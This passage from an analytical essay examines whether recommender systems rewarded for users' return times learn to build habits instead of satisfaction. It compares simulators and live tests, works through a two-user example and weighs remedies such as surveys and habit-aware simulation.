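| RecSim's SlateQ environment | Time budget runs out | No returns | No | No | Item quality | Watching during the visit |
| KuaiSim | Patience runs out | Last immediate reward plus personal and general terms | No | No | Clicks, long views and other responses | Immediate reward or early return |
| RLUR (live) | User's decision | User's decision | Possible, not modeled | No | Early return | Early return, watching, interactions, novelty |
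| GFN4Retention (live) | User's decision | User's decision | Possible, not modeled | No | Early return | Early return, multiplied by a term for watching |
| FeedRec's simulator | Chance, depending on variety | Variety of the items | No | No | Clicks, browsing and return | Clicks, browsing and return |
| KuaiEnv | Repeated categories | No returns | No | No | Response to each video | Total over the session |
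| Departing bandits | Leaving after no click | No returns | Yes | No | A click | Clicks before departure |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Impulse lapses and nothing is left to gain | Whether a visit is worth the time | Yes | No, only impulse | Net value of the visit | Session length |
| Two-speed model of Agarwal and colleagues | Not modeled | Base rate plus fast and slow effects of past visits | No | No | The slow effect | Estimated usefulness |
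| Bolis and colleagues | User's choice | User's choice | No | Yes | Rewards in the simulated world | Accepted suggestions |
| AddictSim | A gap of more than an hour | Not modeled | No | Within a session only | Predicted click plus share watched | No recommender training |

None of these models combines a habit that lasts from one visit to the next with a reward for return times. Only the model of Bolis and colleagues includes such a habit, and its recommender gets no reward for an early return in itself.

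### Two users with the same hour a day

Two hypothetical users each spend one hour a day in the app and 23 hours away from it. User A opens it once a day, watches for 60 minutes and is glad she did. User B opens it every four hours, day and night, watches for 10 minutes each time and values her visits less. A's return time is 23 hours and B's is about 3.8 hours.

A recommender may be able to move a user from A's pattern towards B's, and the scores below show what it would gain by doing so. Lower scores are better for return times, and higher scores are better for watching.

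| Score | User A | User B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return times, discounted by session | 460 hours | 77 hours | B |
| Return times, discounted by day | 460 hours | 450 hours | B, barely |
| RLUR's normalized return times, 10-hour threshold | 47 | 60 | A |
| Watch time, discounted by session | 1,200 minutes | 200 minutes | A |
| Return time in whole days | 1 day | 1 day | Neither |
| Watch time in one visit | 60 minutes | 10 minutes | A |

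The first row uses the discount factor of 0.95 between sessions that Cai and colleagues chose for RLUR. The weights 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … add up to 20, so the sums are 20 · 23 = 460 hours for A and 20 · 3.83 = 77 hours for B. B's sum is lower, even though she is away for as many hours a day as A, because twenty sessions take A twenty days and B a little over three.

Discounting by elapsed time instead of by session, at 0.95 per day, removes nearly all of B's advantage. But over any fixed period, the time a user spends away is the period minus the time she spends in the app, so an objective that discounts by the day comes close to rewarding total time in the app. Discounting by session rewards frequent visits, and neither objective depends on how much the user values her visits.

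RLUR's normalization, which divides each return time by a predicted return time and caps the result at 3, can reverse the order of A and B. Suppose the prediction uses a threshold of 10 hours, and the model estimates a 2% chance that A returns within that time and a 98% chance that B does. The predicted return times are then 9.8 hours for A and 12 minutes for B. A's return time of 23 hours gives a score of 23/9.8, or about 2.3, while B's score reaches the cap of 3.

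A's advantage here comes from the formula badly underestimating B's return time and has nothing to do with satisfaction. With a threshold of 3 hours and a 2% chance for both users, B would score 1.3 and A would reach the cap. If the predictions were exact, both would score 1. Under the 10-hour threshold, moving A to B's pattern would still be beneficial for a while, because her score would fall from 2.3 to 0.4 until the model learned her new routine.

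RLUR also rewards watching. If its second critic discounts by session too, A's long visits earn six times as much as B's short ones, so this part of the objective favors A, while the return times favor B. With the published weights and no rescaling, watch time would outweigh return time, because the two users' discounted watch time differs by 60,000 seconds and their normalized return times can differ by at most 60 points. B therefore doesn't necessarily get the better score from the full objective.

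KuaiSim can't distinguish A from B by return time because Zhao and colleagues count each day as one session. B's six checks merge into one, and both users return after one day. If B clicks less than A because she values the videos less, the simulator can tell them apart, but its return rule then lowers her chance of coming back the next day, although she never misses a day. If she clicks as much as A, the simulator treats the two as equally satisfied.

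RecSim's SlateQ environment scores only the visit itself, so A's visit earns six times as much as one of B's. In the environment, the main possible reason for the difference is the quality of the videos. If both users start with a budget of 20 minutes and pick a four-minute video from every list, then for their sessions to last 60 and 10 minutes under the bonus formula of Ie and colleagues, A's videos would need an average quality of about 2.5 and B's about −3.8. B's figure is below the average for the environment's worst topic, but B might be watching decent videos between other tasks.

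In the two-speed model, the ranking depends on how long each effect lasts. Suppose each of A's visits leads to 0.4 further visits through usefulness, an effect that fades at a rate of 0.1 per day, and each of B's visits leads to 0.4 through impulse, which fades at 2 per day. A day of B's checks then triggers 2.4 further visits, but almost none of them come more than a week later, while about half of the 0.4 visits triggered by each of A's visits do. A recommender that ranks by the slow effect would favor what A watched.

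If B's checks instead build a habit that fades as slowly as usefulness, about 1.2 of her 2.4 extra visits come after the first week. The estimation would then count each of her sessions as just as useful as A's, so the ranking is reliable only for users whose habits fade quickly.

### Does rewarding return encourage habit?

The argument that it does has four premises:

- Habit makes people return more often.
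- Recommendations can build habit.
- A policy trained on returns can find such recommendations.
- The reward does not penalize them.

If all four hold, training pushes the recommender towards building habits, but we can't infer from them how strongly. If satisfying people shortens return times more than building routines does, the recommender will mostly learn to satisfy them.

It is almost true by definition that habit brings people back, and the payment experiment by Allcott and colleagues supports this, but the size of the effect is still an open question.

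The evidence that recommendations build habit is weaker. *Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, 2026) links infinite scrolling to unintended, habitual use and later regret, but the feed scrolls the same way whichever videos the recommender picks. *A Necessary Evil* (2026), a study of teenagers' privacy and safety settings, notes that it has been easier to show how the advertising business shapes platform design than to justify popular talk of addiction.

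What people see does seem to matter within a visit. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* applies AddictSim's addiction model to other services and reports almost no growing pull in a log of shopping advertisements. In an app with mixed content, the pull lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. The comparison involves different apps and users, so it only suggests that the type of content makes a difference.

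A direct test would give randomly chosen users a new recommender for two months, then switch them back to the old one. If they still opened the app more often than other users after the switch but rated their visits no higher, the new recommendations would probably have built a routine that outlasted them. None of the live tests described so far switched users back.

A policy can find habit-building recommendations without any concept of habit. Those recommendations only have to differ from others in ways the policy can control, and the earlier returns they produce have to happen soon enough to affect training. RLUR's live test suggests this is possible, because active users opened the app more often, whether out of habit or enjoyment.

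Habits that take weeks to form are harder for the policy to discover. Because RLUR discounts by session, the weight of a return time halves within about two weeks for user A, who visits less often, but within a little over two days for user B. The policy is therefore more likely to discover a slow habit in people who don't yet visit often, who also have the most room to visit more.

The reward formulas in RLUR, GFN4Retention and FeedRec don't penalize habit, since they have no term for regret or for visits the user would rather not have made.

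The next table applies the premises to four models and to a live platform.

| Setting | Habit raises return | Recommendations build habit | A policy can find them | Reward leaves habit unpenalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlateQ environment | No, users never return | No | No | Yes |
| KuaiSim | Only as a pattern in the user's history | Not separately from satisfaction | Not separately from satisfaction | Yes |
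| Two-speed model | Only under the name of usefulness or as part of the base rate | Only under the name of usefulness | Only under the name of usefulness | Yes |
| Bolis and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, in part | Yes, but it rewards acceptance |
| Live platform | Yes | Plausible, not measured | Plausible, not measured | Yes, for the rewards above |

KuaiSim's return rule uses a user's past return times, so a run of early returns can make another early return more likely, as a habit would. A run that came from enjoyment has the same effect, and the simulator has no separate variable for habit or enjoyment.

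KuaiSim has no habit variable, and none of its simulated users could come back sooner while enjoying their visits less. If a team trains a policy in KuaiSim and finds that clicks rise while return times fall, it therefore can't conclude that the policy brings people back by pleasing them. The simulator also can't be used to show that return rewards build habits.

### The case for rewarding return

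Engineers can rarely reward true satisfaction directly, so in practice the alternatives to rewarding return are clicks and watch time. Return has advantages over both. A user can click on clickbait and regret it seconds later, but to come back next month, she has to choose the app again after experiencing what it offers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that long-run return is therefore more likely to be a deliberate choice. Engineers can also measure return for all users, whereas only a tiny share answer questionnaires.

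Several long experiments support this defense. *Evaluating for the long term*, which draws on a workshop of 26 experts, collects cases in which better quality reduced activity at first and increased it later:

- Facebook removed some quality rules from the ranking for a random group of users, with the largest effect from the rules against clickbait and low-quality advertising sites. After a month these users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.
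- YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above that of the comparison group after three months.
- Facebook limited notifications to relevant ones. Time spent fell initially but was higher than in the comparison group after a year.

In each case, a recommender would have learned the wrong behavior from the first few weeks of activity and the right behavior from long-run activity. Experts at the workshop considered such reversals rare overall but more common when a change affects content quality, where the difference between satisfying people and merely holding their attention matters most.

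Retention also seems hard to raise with simple tricks. Zhang and colleagues write in their ConAlign paper that most changes to mature recommenders have negligible or negative effects on long-term engagement, while their own method raised both diversity and retention. This is weaker support, because retention would also be hard to move if most users already came back out of habit.

The defense of retention rewards is strongest for long-term measures, such as whether someone still uses the app in six months. It gives much less support to rewarding a return after 4 hours more than a return after 23 hours. Users A and B both come back every day, and both would count as retained in six months if they kept their routines. A platform could therefore accept the defense in full and still drop the part of the reward that favors B.

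### Asking users

A survey is the most direct remedy, and Li and colleagues have shown that a ranking model can learn from very few answers. They added a small side network that learns from the questionnaire which of two videos a user would find more satisfying. The main model uses the side network's output, but training on clicks and watching can't change the side network, so the far larger amount of behavioral data doesn't override what it learned from the answers. An additional loss trains the main model to rank satisfying videos above dissatisfying ones. Removing any of these parts made the rankings worse.

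The choice of survey question also matters. User B might answer "satisfied" after every video and still wish she checked the app less. A question about the past week, such as whether her time in the app was well spent, would fit her case better. Weekly surveys also get few answers. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) reports this problem on a research platform for news, whose developers had kept the surveys short and were considering paying people to respond.

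Even a survey that few users answer can collect enough data to compare two recommenders. Suppose a platform with 100 million users asks each of them once a year whether they are satisfied, and 2% respond, giving about 5,500 answers a day. Detecting a rise in satisfied users from 60% to 61% takes roughly 38,000 answers per group, so a test that split the whole platform in half would need about two weeks. Training a recommender to respond to each person's weekly regrets would take far more data.

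People who answer the questionnaire may also differ from those who don't. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a method for reducing bias in satisfaction labels. Adding it to Li and colleagues' model improved retention, watching and interactions, which the researchers took as evidence of better alignment with true satisfaction. But surveys are used because behavior is only indirect evidence of satisfaction, so the researchers would need answers from people who normally ignore the questionnaire to show this.

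### Looking at returns after a long break

Another remedy is to count only returns after a long absence. In the two-speed example, the impulsive effect is almost gone after a week, while half of the useful effect is still to come. The recommender would finally get some credit for the man with the dripping tap, who comes back after a month when something else breaks.

Habit may not fade that fast. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, the reduction in use that remained after the payments ended shrank by only about 2% per day, so around 86% of it would remain after a week. Cues can also revive a routine, so someone who doesn't open the app during a holiday may open it automatically on her first tram ride home.

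The platform can cue a return by sending a notification. In a Pinterest test described in *UniPinRec* (2026), better recommendations in notifications raised the number of users who opened them by 0.91% overall and by 1.72% among dormant users. A return that starts with a notification is therefore poor evidence that the person missed the app. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* uses a target in which nearly absent users become active on several days a week. This target has a different weakness, because forming a new habit would count as success.

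This measure has an even worse side effect as a training reward, because if only returns after seven days are rewarded, a recommender gains by making people stay away that long. Long breaks are safer to use in evaluation. Researchers could pay randomly chosen users of two recommenders to stay away for two months, turn off notifications, and compare how many come back and how they rate their first visits back.

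### Giving simulated users a habit

Designers could also add habit to the simulator, for example by carrying AddictSim's stock of past use over from day to day:

habit tomorrow = (1 − δ) · habit today + use today

where δ is the share that wears off each day. The choice of unit matters a great deal. With δ = 0.02 and use measured in minutes, A and B both end up with a stock of 60/0.02 = 3,000. If the formula counts visits instead, A's stock settles at 50 and B's at 300. Counting visits is closer to the psychologists' definition of habit, and counting only visits that follow the same cue would be closer still.

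The chance of return would then depend on both satisfaction and the habit stock, and the program would report the two separately, so a designer could see whether a policy shortened return times by making visits more satisfying or more habitual. The strengths of the two effects would be guesses until someone estimated them from experiments. The 2% decay used here is also a rough value, because people who keep using an app keep rebuilding the habit.

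Adding the variable doesn't protect users if return remains the only reward, because a recommender trained on these simulated users would learn to exploit their habits. The designer would have to penalize habitual visits that the simulated user values little, or use the habit model only to test policies trained elsewhere.

### Changing the reason people return

Nobody knows how much habit and satisfaction each contribute to users returning, so designers can test the same policy on several kinds of simulated users. Ie and colleagues did this in RecSim by varying how users click, and the same approach would work for varying why they return.

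In an invented example, a recommender can follow one of two policies. Under the first, visits have a value of 0.8 and habit strength settles at 0.4. The second uses more cliffhangers, and has a visit value of 0.5 and a habit strength of 0.8. One group of users returns based on satisfaction, another out of habit, and a third on a fixed daily schedule. The chance of a next-day return is 0.2 plus half the visit value in the first group, and 0.2 plus half the habit strength in the second.

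| Policy | Return if satisfaction drives it | Return if habit drives it | Return if a schedule drives it | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More useful videos | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.8 |
| More cliffhangers | 45% | 60% | 50% | 0.5 |

Return rates are higher with the useful videos in the first group, higher with the cliffhangers in the second, and indistinguishable between the policies in the third. The value of a visit is higher with the useful videos in all three groups. A designer who tested only the first group would conclude that return rate is a good measure of satisfaction.

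This remedy is the easiest place to start because it needs no new data. It can show which policies need a closer look before launch, though not which group resembles real users. If a policy raises return rates only among habit-driven users, the platform should run a live test in which it also surveys users on whether their time was well spent and offers them optional time limits.
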